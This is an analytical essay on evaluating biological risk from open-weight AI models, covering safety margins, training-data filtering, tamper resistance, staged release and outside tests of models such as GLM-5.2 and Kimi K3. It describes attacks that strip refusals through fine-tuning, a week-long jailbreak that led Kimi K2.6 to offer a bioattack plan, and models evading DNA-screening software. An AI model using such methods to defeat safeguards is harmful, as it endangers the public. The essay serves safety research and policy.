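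The framework also calls for retesting after material changes, such as new training methods or better agent abilities. If the weights are already public, a retest is useful only for informing the next release and warning other people.

According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's code of practice treats a company that modifies a model as its provider if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That could place duties on a biology start-up that retrains an open model and publishes the result. METR said OpenAI's experiment had left out this case. The original developer still can't leave a smaller margin, because an attacker won't follow the code.

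### Whether the margin only has to last until a better open model appears

A developer might object that a year is too long. Once somebody publishes a better open-weight model, attackers will presumably switch to it, and later improvements to the old one will hardly matter.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If that lag continues, in about four months anyone will be able to download a model as good as today's best closed one. If the 6-point gain builds up evenly over the year, 2 points of it come in the first four months. Counting only those 2 points lowers the total on the invented test from 58 to 54, which is exactly at the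 threshold and so still fails.

The objection is partly right. Most new tools will also work with the newer model, so an attacker who can run either has little reason to improve the weaker one. A developer that publishes a model much weaker than existing open models can therefore leave a smaller margin. It doesn't need a forecast to justify this, because the stronger models are already public.

The four-month figure is uncertain for a model close to the best open models. Epoch AI earlier estimated three months, and its *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. In cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. None of these figures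 is specific to biology. With a seven-month wait, the later gain is 3.5 points and the total is 55.5.

These lags also describe how quickly open models caught up in the past, when developers kept publishing them. The next developer may not publish its model, particularly if that model is more dangerous. An older model may also stay attractive, for example because it needs fewer chips. When a better model appears, people can use its answers to train the older one.

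The more serious problem is that each developer can use the argument to shift responsibility to the next. Suppose new tools push a model past the danger threshold ten months after its release. This adds little risk if people can already download a better model that is also past the threshold. But if every other developer had left enough margin, no such model would exist, and the older model would be the first dangerous one anybody could download. The argument works only if some other developer has published a model that the rule should have stopped. That developer could have made the same argument about the model expected after its own. Every release could look reasonable while the public models together moved past the threshold, as with a series of small marginal increases.

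## Measures that reduce the proof needed: filtered training data, tamper resistance and staged release

A developer whose model fails the margin test can change the model by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or making the safeguards harder to remove. It can also open access in stages.

On the invented test, the model's score and the three allowances came to 58, which was 4 points above the danger threshold. Suppose the developer trains the model again on filtered data and the new version scores r points lower. An attacker can try to put back what the filter took out. If he recovers a share f of the lost points, the filter has lowered the worst case by only

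r × (1 − f).

If filtering removes 10 points and the attacker recovers 30% of them, the total falls to 51 and the model passes. If the attacker recovers 70%, the total is 55 and the model still fails. Testing the filtered model as it comes out of training measures only r, the points removed, so the developer also needs evidence about f, the fraction the attacker recovers. Tamper resistance is meant to keep f low. Staged release changes neither r nor f, but it gives the developer more time and outside help to measure them before publishing the weights.

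### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

Filtering training data is meant to stop a model from learning dangerous material at all, whereas refusal training leaves the knowledge in place. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences, and the best evidence for it comes from *Deep Ignorance*. For that paper, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and their co-authors trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on the same amount of text, varying mainly how much biology they filtered out.

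The filter had two stages. A simple program first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which another model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on biology relevant to weapons. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier then processed the rest and discarded those it classified as dangerous. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist had flagged, more than 8% of the total. Casper and colleagues note that many of the discarded documents were harmless.

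The researchers tested the models on the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, so the researchers dropped those that other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They also showed no loss of general knowledge.

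The researchers then retrained the filtered models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Safeguards added to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps. Retraining on Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid the other defences the researchers tried.

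Each attack's ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two chips, which costs about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. The attacker that OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss had a seven-figure budget. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can defeat a cheap attack that defeats other safeguards, but it does not show what a well-funded group could do.

### When someone supplies the missing information

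A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and his co-authors wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Someone could therefore supply the missing information by connecting such a model to a search engine.

The researchers reply that the model would add little, because a person with the same search engine could read the paper without it. This is a fair point about looking up a single fact, but it is less convincing for a model that can find 50 papers, compare them and explain the result to a novice.

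Combining the filter with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material but not of harmless material, gave better results. Models with both defences resisted answering even with the abstract in the prompt. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the papers. A release case that relies on filtering should include this combined attack, because any competent team would think of it.

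The researchers also trained the models on false biology, hoping that errors would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that the false documents familiarised the models with biological concepts and so helped them guess.

### Two filters that achieved less

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, although OpenAI had halved several of gpt-oss's biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues had used the same training to remove refusals from both models, and the two had similar scores in general science and mathematics. If the missing data had mattered much, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini in biology.

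Halving the data is a mild intervention, though. If a model's score rises by s points for every tenfold increase in biology data, halving the data costs

s × log₁₀(2) ≈ 0.3 × s.

If s is 8, the loss is 2.4 points, which could easily be within the error on these tests. OpenAI also removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's data with filters it had built for GPT-4o. If it used them for o4-mini as well, the comparison can't show the filters' effect. Casper and colleagues conclude that the success of filtering may depend on the details of the filter, and complain that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed.

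The other disappointing result concerns Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA instead of ordinary text. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe how researchers tested this safeguard with a set of evaluations called BioRiskEval. The researchers retrained a version with 7 billion weights on a small set of related viruses. Within 50 training steps, which took less than an hour on one chip, the model could predict the missing sequences about as well as harmless ones from its original training.

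The researchers also found that, before any retraining, the model's internal signals contained useful information about the effects of mutations. But its predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real effects, where 1 would be perfect. Wei and colleagues consider that far too low for reliable malicious use. The experiment shows that the filter was weak, but it doesn't establish that Evo 2 is dangerous.

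| Model | What the developers left out | What testers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* models, 6.9 billion weights | In the strictest version, every document caught by the blocklist | Up to 10,000 steps of retraining | Strong resistance |
| gpt-oss-120b | About half of several biology datasets, plus material caught by older filters | Removed refusals and compared it with o4-mini | No visible loss in biology |
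| Evo 2, 7 billion weights | Viruses that infect humans | 50 steps of retraining | Ability to predict the missing sequences returned |

### Why these results may not carry over to large language models

Related viruses share much of their genetic sequence, so a DNA model can learn a good deal about a virus from its relatives. Practical knowledge is often harder to infer from related text. Someone who has read about ten laboratory techniques can't necessarily work out the trick that makes an eleventh succeed. The Evo 2 result may therefore understate how well filtering would work in a language model. Casper and colleagues add that the effects of filtering seem to last when developers remove a whole field of science, but not when they remove a narrow topic within it.

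Filtering may work less well in a leading model than in the small language models tested in *Deep Ignorance*. Beam has more than 70 times as many weights as those models. Suppose a dangerous fact appears in 100 documents and a filter removes 95. A large model might learn the fact from one or two of the remaining five, even if a small model would learn nothing from all five. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering, or whether dangerous abilities can emerge from documents that a filter correctly judged harmless.

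The tests in *Deep Ignorance* also measured factual knowledge, not whether a model could plan an experiment or diagnose why one failed. A strong reasoning model might work out some of what the filter removed, or know enough to search for it.

A developer can't easily settle this with a direct comparison, because it would have to train its largest model twice. It could instead train pairs of smaller models at several sizes, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and check whether the filter's effect shrinks as the models grow. It could also compare the finished model with others of similar general ability, as OpenAI did with o4-mini. But as Casper and colleagues point out, a developer may not learn that its filter failed until the end of a long training run, when repeating the run is very expensive.

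### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training protects a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In 2023, Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models", which were meant to be harder to adapt to harmful uses. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR, a method intended to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. According to Tse and colleagues, such work aims to make removing a safeguard take an amount of effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning.

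The methods haven't achieved this so far. According to *Deep Ignorance*, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Tse and colleagues cite the same work, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, for a broader warning that the usual evaluations can make safeguards seem more durable than they are. This can easily happen when researchers test a defence mainly against attacks similar to those it was built to resist.

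"Unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge, have done no better. Tse and colleagues report that these methods tend to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone the effects of leading methods.

The 2026 evidence is not much more encouraging. All five models with tamper-resistant training failed in the tests by Hossain and colleagues described earlier. Bengio and colleagues call the research promising but say that robust protection has been hard to achieve. In July 2026, Anthropic published a newer idea, which is to confine selected capabilities to separate modules during the original training so that the developer can leave those modules out of a release. This might let a company offer a biology module to vetted customers and publish a model without it, but researchers have shown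 it only at small scale. Until some method survives serious independent attacks on full-size models, developers shouldn't treat tamper-resistant training as a reason to reduce their safety margin.

### What a claim of durability must include

A developer that says its safeguards "resist fine-tuning" has claimed very little unless it also says which attacks it tried, how much they cost and how many times it ran them.

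The tests should include some attacks that the designers of the defence did not use in development. Ideally, a separate team would choose these attacks after the defence is finished. For a filtered model, the team should be free to combine search tools with new training data.

The developer should state the attack budget in money, data and expertise, since the number of training steps can be misleading. For example, it might report that no attack costing less than $100,000 and using public data raised the biology score above 45. Readers could then judge whether a likely attacker could spend more.

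Repeated runs matter because an attacker needs to succeed only once and can then share the result. The attack on biological knowledge in *Deep Ignorance* consisted of four runs, for which the researchers reported the average and the spread. If four independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is

1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%.

After 20 failures the bound is about 14%, and an attacker with a 14% chance per run would still have a 95% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. The developer should therefore report its most successful attack as well as the average. It should also vary the attack settings. The four runs in *Deep Ignorance* were long but all used the same learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, whereas Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each kind of attack.

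### Hosting first, weights last

Staged release predates the present debate. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then published progressively larger versions until it released the full model in November. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA only to approved researchers, but somebody posted them online about a week later.

A developer that wants to stage a release today would usually begin by hosting the model. The misuse it records while hosting is a poor guide to what people would do with the weights, but customers will also build tools around the model and find abilities that the developer missed. If their best tools raise the biology score from 43 to 47 in six months, the developer can replace part of its guess about later gains with a measurement. It can also fix faults that users discover.

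Next, the developer can give vetted testers access to the weights so that they can remove the refusals, retrain the model and attack its filter. Their results are one of the few ways to find out how much the developer's own testers missed. This is also the time to enter the model in a laboratory trial, if one is running.

Giving testers their own copies of the weights creates a risk of leaks. If 50 organisations each have a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting testers work there, although some testers will find that restrictive.

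Publishing the weights comes last. The earlier stages are useful only if the developer is prepared to act on what it learns and allows enough time for the results to arrive. The laboratory trial in 2025 ran for eight weeks, so a two-week stage would be too short for a similar trial.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected security partners received access first, in controlled environments. Z.AI acknowledged in its announcement that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

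The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, as saying that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. It reports that Z.AI also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Z.AI could enforce these limits only on its own service. ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) adds that the licence requires some larger hosting companies to pass a security review by Z.AI, but an attacker running the model privately would ignore the licence.

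The public evidence from the release concerns hacking rather than biology. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists tests of coding, cybersecurity, office work and general academic knowledge, but none of biological risk. It also doesn't report what the security partners found. They may have asked some biology questions, but a security company is an unusual choice to judge whether a model could help someone grow a virus.

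There was reason to check GLM-5.3 for biological risk. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had found that the safeguards on the previous model, GLM-5.2, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those on the American models it tested for comparison. Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model and credits all of the improvement to later training, so the new model's basic knowledge of biology may have changed little. But GLM-5.3 is much better at long tasks, where fine-tuned gpt-oss had been weakest in SecureBio's tests, so biology results for GLM-5.2 would not have been enough to assess it.

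GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so comparing them also provides evidence about how much further training can improve a model. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so another group with similar skill and resources might have achieved a similar gain. There is no evidence that biology scores would rise as fast, but it would be risky to assume that later training can add only a few points.

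### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Concordia AI and Z.AI used GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release in their 2026 framework. Z.AI helped write the framework, so the example isn't independent evidence that the release was careful enough.

Tse and colleagues adapted an earlier framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Many of the earlier framework's rules assume that a developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a model. The new version keeps the same six stages, from identifying risks to governance, but replaces the rules that fail once the weights are public. It covers misuse and accidents but not loss of control over AI, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open weights make that worse.

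Developers decide how much capability is too much by considering where people might run the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced group could achieve with it and how much harm society could withstand. Tse and colleagues want one overall judgement rather than a separate threshold for each factor. Under their approach, the same model could be acceptable in one year and unacceptable in another if defences such as DNA screening had changed.

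The result places the model in one of the three zones described earlier: green for full release, yellow for restricted or staged access, and red for suspension. Open weights make the most difference in the yellow zone. A company with a hosted model can manage a yellow rating by checking users' identities, filtering requests and monitoring use. These measures don't protect published weights. Tse and colleagues therefore say that the remaining risk depends largely on whether the safety training survives further training, and that developers should report more uncertainty about that risk than they would for a hosted model.

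If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the framework offers only partial remedies. Developers can try to trace altered copies through hidden markers in the weights, and sites such as Hugging Face can check who downloads the model. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that people can defeat the markers with some effort, and that restrictions on the original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

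A developer in the yellow zone therefore can't use the safeguards on its hosted service as a reason to move the model to green. It needs new evidence that the danger is lower than it feared, a safer version of the model, or better defences in society. The framework doesn't set a minimum length for the yellow stage or specify which test results should end it, so a developer could publish the weights after two weeks without learning anything more about the model's biological risk.

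## Chinese open-weight models and the tests made after their release

Outsiders usually can't test a leading Chinese model until anyone can download it. GLM-5.3 was an exception, because Z.AI gave selected security partners two weeks with the model before publishing the weights.

Most of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, which makes them the main practical case. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release on 16 June 2026. Reflection AI, an American company, claims only that its model Beam advances the "Western" open-weight frontier, and compares it with GLM-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro are in the same leading group. An American developer that argues from marginal risk will therefore mostly compare its model with Chinese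 ones, so it needs to know how dangerous they are.

### What Chinese developers and researchers have published

The developers have published little about their models' biological risk. Z.AI's model card for GLM-5.3 lists no test of it. According to CAISI, the company also reported no results on safeguards or hacking for GLM-5.2. As of mid-2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba had reported no biology tests of their models. Moonshot's claims about Kimi K3, as reported by CBS News, are about general capability. The company says that the model trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some leading closed models at certain tasks, such as rebuilding software from scratch. The fullest set of biology scores for Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max appears to come from a competitor, Reflection AI.

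A developer that publishes no test results may still have run tests. It may have kept the results private because it thought the details were dangerous, or because nobody required it to publish them. American companies, including Meta, have also kept such results private.

Chinese researchers outside these companies have been more forthcoming. Shanghai AI Lab (2025) tested a range of models in July 2025 and sorted them into zones. A model enters the yellow zone when it crosses an early-warning line that calls for stronger safety measures. For biological and chemical risks, the lab was "unable to rule out the possibility of most models residing in the yellow zone". It said it would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment to reach a firmer conclusion. Anthropic had similar doubts about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, but it could add safeguards because it hosted the model. *Frontier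 AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the lab's assessment in February 2026.

Concordia AI has worked more on rules than on tests. Its general framework with Shanghai AI Lab sets red lines for biological threats, among other dangers. In the open-weight framework, Tse and colleagues write that TC260, a Chinese standards body, recommends clearer rules on how developers of open models disclose risks. China therefore has published standards and some published testing, but its developers mostly do not report their own models' biology results before release, and a case for release needs those results.

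### What outsiders found about biology

The results in the table come from a safety non-profit (SaferAI), a government agency (CAISI), a company that helps organisations defend their AI systems (Mindgard) and a rival developer (Reflection AI).

| Evaluator | Model | How the testers ran it | Biology tests | Result | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | Z.AI's hosted service, refusals left in | Dual-use tasks | No refusals, and a few months behind leading closed models | After release |
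| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Downloaded weights, refusals left in | Private set of sensitive questions | Answered fewer than other Chinese models and far more than American ones | 22 days after release |
| Mindgard | Kimi K2.6 | Jailbroken with prompts | Open-ended conversation | Offered a plan for a biological attack | After release |
| Reflection AI | Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.8 Max and others | Refusals left in | Four knowledge tests, two agent tasks and a refusal test | Top scores far above the expert baselines, with few refusals | November 2026, about five months after GLM-5.2 |
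| Reflection AI | Kimi K3 | Refusals left in, used by ten novices | Five-hour planning exercise | Eight of the ten scored zero | November 2026 |

SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2 is a rare case in which testing a hosted service gives decent evidence about the weights. The model refused nothing, so refusals can't have hidden what it could do. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

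CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers. It checked the set-up by reproducing two of the scores Z.AI had reported, which more testers should do. On biology, it measured how willing the model was to answer sensitive questions and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were right. A model that confidently made things up could therefore have scored as badly as one that knew the subject.

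CAISI found some refusals where SaferAI found none, probably because they tested different kinds of requests. In CAISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but none of the technical tasks that involved building an attack. If the model treats biology the same way, it will answer questions that sound like a researcher's and refuse only those that sound malicious.

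CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with classifiers switched on, and compared them with GLM-5.2 running without classifiers. This is a fair comparison of what users can obtain, but some of the difference comes from the classifiers. A company hosting GLM-5.2 could add such filters, and an American company would lose its own if it published its weights. CAISI says its figures are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open model, because people can also remove the model's refusals.

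Reflection AI's figures avoid this problem because it compared only open models. It ran the BioTIER prompts on 13 of them, including its own. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the hazardous requests, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. The other ten models refused 35.9% or fewer. Eight of those ten are Chinese, but Inkling from Thinking Machines and Nemotron 3 Ultra from Nvidia are American, so weak refusals are common among open-weight models generally.

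Mindgard's result is the most alarming, but probably the least informative about biology. CBS News reports that the company spent a week prompting Kimi K2.6, after which the model produced dangerous material on several subjects and offered to write a detailed plan for an attack with AI-designed pathogens. A model without knowledge of biology could make the same offer. The test shows that an attacker can get past Kimi K2.6's refusals without modifying its weights.

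### How much biology the models know

Reflection AI also ran four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. For each test, the table shows the highest score by a Chinese model, the expert baseline, and the score that SecureBio measured for GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

| Test | Expert baseline | Highest Chinese score | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 56.2% |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 60.7% (GLM-5.2) | 64.7% |
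| Virology, questions without images | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | Not comparable |
| Very specialised biology | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 53.2% |

The Chinese models score far above the experts on all four tests and within about five points of GPT-5.5 on three. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is rough because SecureBio and Reflection AI didn't always use the same version of a test. With 100 questions, a score near 60% also has a 95% margin of error of about ten points either way. There is some further doubt about the scores on the specialised test because a jury of three open models marked the answers. The jury included GLM-5.2, which helped to mark its own answers.

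Still, the scores are unlikely to be badly wrong, because Meta's earlier figures for Kimi K3 on molecular biology and human pathogens are within half a point of Reflection AI's.

On practical tasks at a computer, GLM-5.2 succeeded in every attempt to design DNA fragments for ten target sequences. This fits Kimi K2.5's strong results in the earlier ABC-Bench study. Kimi K3 had the highest score, 46.2%, on getting modified sequences past DNA-screening software. This test also used only ten sequences, and nobody ordered any DNA, so it doesn't show that a supplier would have accepted an order.

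These results rule out the argument that the leading Chinese models are harmless because they know too little biology. The results don't show how much help a serious attacker could get by modifying the models, because none of the testers in the table removed the refusals from the weights or trained a model to be better at biology. OpenAI did both to gpt-oss before releasing it, but no comparable result exists for the stronger Chinese models that came later.

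### What novices did with Kimi K3

Reflection AI also tested whether Kimi K3 helps people write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus in a laboratory. It recruited 20 people with no science background and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used Kimi K3 and ten used an early version of Beam. They had five hours and no other source of information. A specialist marked the plans against a list of 14 things a workable protocol should contain.

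The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group averaged 0.4, but one person with Kimi K3 scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 group's average falls to about 1.1. Eight people with Kimi K3 and nine with Beam scored zero.

The trial can't support Reflection AI's firm conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. Nobody in it worked with the internet alone, so there is no baseline for measuring help. The sample is also small. If two people in ten get a score above zero, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 56%. And it's odd to set aside the person who scored 56 as an outlier, since a weapon needs only one capable builder. That score might reflect an unusually able participant, a lucky conversation or generous marking. Repeating the trial with a hundred people would help to distinguish these explanations, as would reading that person's conversation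 with the model.

The difference between the two groups is also hard to interpret. Beam refuses hazardous requests much more often than Kimi K3, so its users may have scored lower because it wouldn't help them. That safety advantage would be lost if someone removed Beam's refusals.

### Why a lag in hacking doesn't transfer to biology

Most published estimates of how far Chinese models trail closed ones come from hacking tests. AISI, for example, based its figure of four to seven months on tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in hacking ability and GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall ability. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places the model near those two models, but reports that it solved none of the challenges in a suite of long attacks, often completing an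 early stage and then failing to build on it.

CAISI and AISI have also published preliminary results for Kimi K3. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network, though TechInformed notes that the network had no defenders and that setting off alarms carried no penalty.

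These figures don't establish the size of any lag in biology, because the gap between two models varies a great deal by subject. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench (21.4% against 40.7%) but almost as high on graduate-level science questions (91.4% against 95.5%).

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share a base model, provide even better evidence. GLM-5.3 more than doubled the older model's score on ExploitBench. On the virology questions in Reflection AI's comparison, GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, while GLM-5.3 scored below 52% and finished outside the top four. On a test of knowledge related to chemical weapons, the score rose only from 77.5% to 78.2%. Axios reported that Z.AI had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to hack. The training made it much better at hacking without any visible gain in virology. A company that trained a model on biology could presumably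 make it much better at virology without any visible gain in hacking.

Turning scores into months adds another difficulty. A lag is

months behind = gap in points ÷ points that closed models gain per month.

Suppose closed models gain six points a month on a hacking test and an open model trails them by 24 points. The open model is then four months behind, and a five-point error in the gap changes that estimate by less than a month. If closed models gain only half a point a month on a biology test, a four-point gap is a lag of eight months, but the same five-point error means the true lag could be anything from zero to 18 months. Once a test stops separating one generation of closed models from the next, it can't be used to estimate how many months behind an open model is.

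Hacking tests also measure something closer to the actual harm than biology tests do. An evaluator can build a realistic network, let the model attack it and see whether the attack succeeds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which looked for the best indicators of each kind of risk, found no single equivalent evaluation for biology. The closest is a laboratory trial like the one in 2025, and nobody appears to have published one that used a leading Chinese model.

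### What testing can still achieve after release

Testing a model after its weights are released can't undo the release. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 quickly but still finished 22 days after Z.AI published it. In that time, a model as popular as gpt-oss-120b would be downloaded more than two million times.

The results remain useful for later releases, because the next developer needs a baseline for marginal risk. The existing baselines are poor, since neither OpenAI nor Reflection AI fine-tuned the rival models in its comparison. Without needing Moonshot's permission, an outside group could now remove Kimi K3's refusals, train it heavily on biology in a secure laboratory and publish only the scores. This would give later developers a proper baseline and show whether Kimi K3 had already passed the danger threshold. If it had, showing that a new model is no worse than Kimi K3 would be a weak argument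 for releasing it.

Defenders can act on the findings too. If public models can design sequences that get past screening software, companies that sell synthetic DNA can test their software with the same models and fix what fails. Health agencies can give surveillance and stockpiles higher priority. These improvements work whichever model an attacker uses.

Tests made after release are also useful to companies that host the models. Many users will rent access from these companies rather than run a model with hundreds of billions of weights themselves. If a hosting company learns that GLM-5.2 freely answers sensitive biology questions, it can put its own classifier in front of the model. This protects against curious or careless users, but not against someone who rents chips and loads the weights privately.

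Finally, a bad result can put pressure on the developer before its next model, though the record so far is mixed. Mindgard told Moonshot about its jailbreak and, according to CBS News, heard nothing back. Z.AI took more care over GLM-5.3, which it announced five weeks after CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, but it gave hacking as its reason, and there is no evidence that CAISI's findings prompted the extra care. The biology gap that CAISI had described remained, since GLM-5.3 was among the models that refused no more than 35.9% of the hazardous BioTIER prompts.

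Pressure would work better if testing were faster or developers released models less often. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 only 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2, and CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 took up more than a third of that period. CAISI had been faster with Kimi K2 Thinking, which it evaluated in November 2025, the month Moonshot released it. A laboratory trial takes far longer, and the developer would probably have released one or two more models before it finished.

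### Who does the testing

Almost everyone who tests Chinese models has some stake in the results. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and its reports compare American models with Chinese ones. It tested filtered American products against unfiltered Chinese weights, which favours the American side. However, CAISI explained this choice, warned that Z.AI's own service might give different results, and reported findings that favour Z.AI, such as its judgement that GLM-5.2 is probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. It also switched off the American models' outer safeguards when it measured capability, so that refusals would not lower their scores.

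The commercial interests are less obvious and don't all favor the same conclusion. OpenAI sells access to closed models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that its president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models with strong hacking skills three days after Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. Mindgard sells protection against the attacks it demonstrates. Reflection AI publishes weights and justifies doing so by comparing Beam with Chinese models, so it benefits if those models look capable and rarely refuse requests. Meta had a similar interest when it tested Kimi K3, so its agreement with Reflection AI is somewhat less reassuring than agreement between a rival and a neutral laboratory would be. On the Chinese side, Concordia AI wrote its open-weight framework with a company that the framework would constrain.

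A tester with a stake in the result can still be right, and readers can check much of CAISI's work. Anyone with enough hardware can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the science and software tests that use public questions. CAISI has good reason to keep its biology questions private, but this makes those results harder to check, and Chinese readers must trust an American agency on the finding they are most likely to dispute. One remedy would be for CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab to run the same questions separately on the same weights and publish both results. If the results agreed, it would be hard to attribute the finding to national bias.

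Supporters of openness reply that these tests would not exist without open weights, and Tse and colleagues list such testing among the main benefits of openness. The argument has considerable merit. Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on its own unpublished software test. CAISI needed nobody's consent to run the test or publish the result, whereas METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review of the gpt-oss tests.

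But the evaluators have made little use of their access to the weights. SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 through Z.AI's own service, as it could have tested a closed model. CAISI downloaded the weights but left the refusals in place. The published record on the leading Chinese models lacks the tests that require the weights, such as stripping the refusals and training the model on biology. Outsiders could also run those tests during a staged release, provided the developer promised not to censor the results.

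## How developers and critics argue from test results to release decisions

A test score alone can't settle whether a developer should publish its model's weights, no matter who runs the test. The decision also depends on judgements about how much risk is acceptable, who must prove what, and how much open weights are worth. OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and their critics have all published reasons that mix these judgements with evidence. Writing those reasons out as premises helps to separate the judgements from the evidence.

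### OpenAI's case for publishing gpt-oss

OpenAI put off the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 to do more safety testing, and published the weights in August. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. After malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss generally scores below o3 in biology.
2. o3 is below High capability.
3. Likely attackers could not make gpt-oss much more capable than OpenAI did.
4. So gpt-oss is below High even in an attacker's hands.
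5. Other open-weight models are nearly as capable, so gpt-oss adds little.
6. It is acceptable to publish a model that is below High and adds little.
7. So OpenAI may publish gpt-oss.

The tests directly support the first premise but only part of the fifth, because OpenAI fine-tuned its own model and not the rivals. The second premise depends on thresholds that OpenAI has not published, and the third is a judgement about strangers. No biology test could support the sixth, because it is about how much risk people should accept in return for an open model.

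Wallace and colleagues first wrote that the results contributed to the release decision, which left room for other reasons, such as the benefits of publishing. They later concluded that the net new harm is limited. This claim does not address the release decision, and readers can check it against the results more easily. But it is also bolder, because harm depends on attackers, materials and defences that the experiment did not measure.

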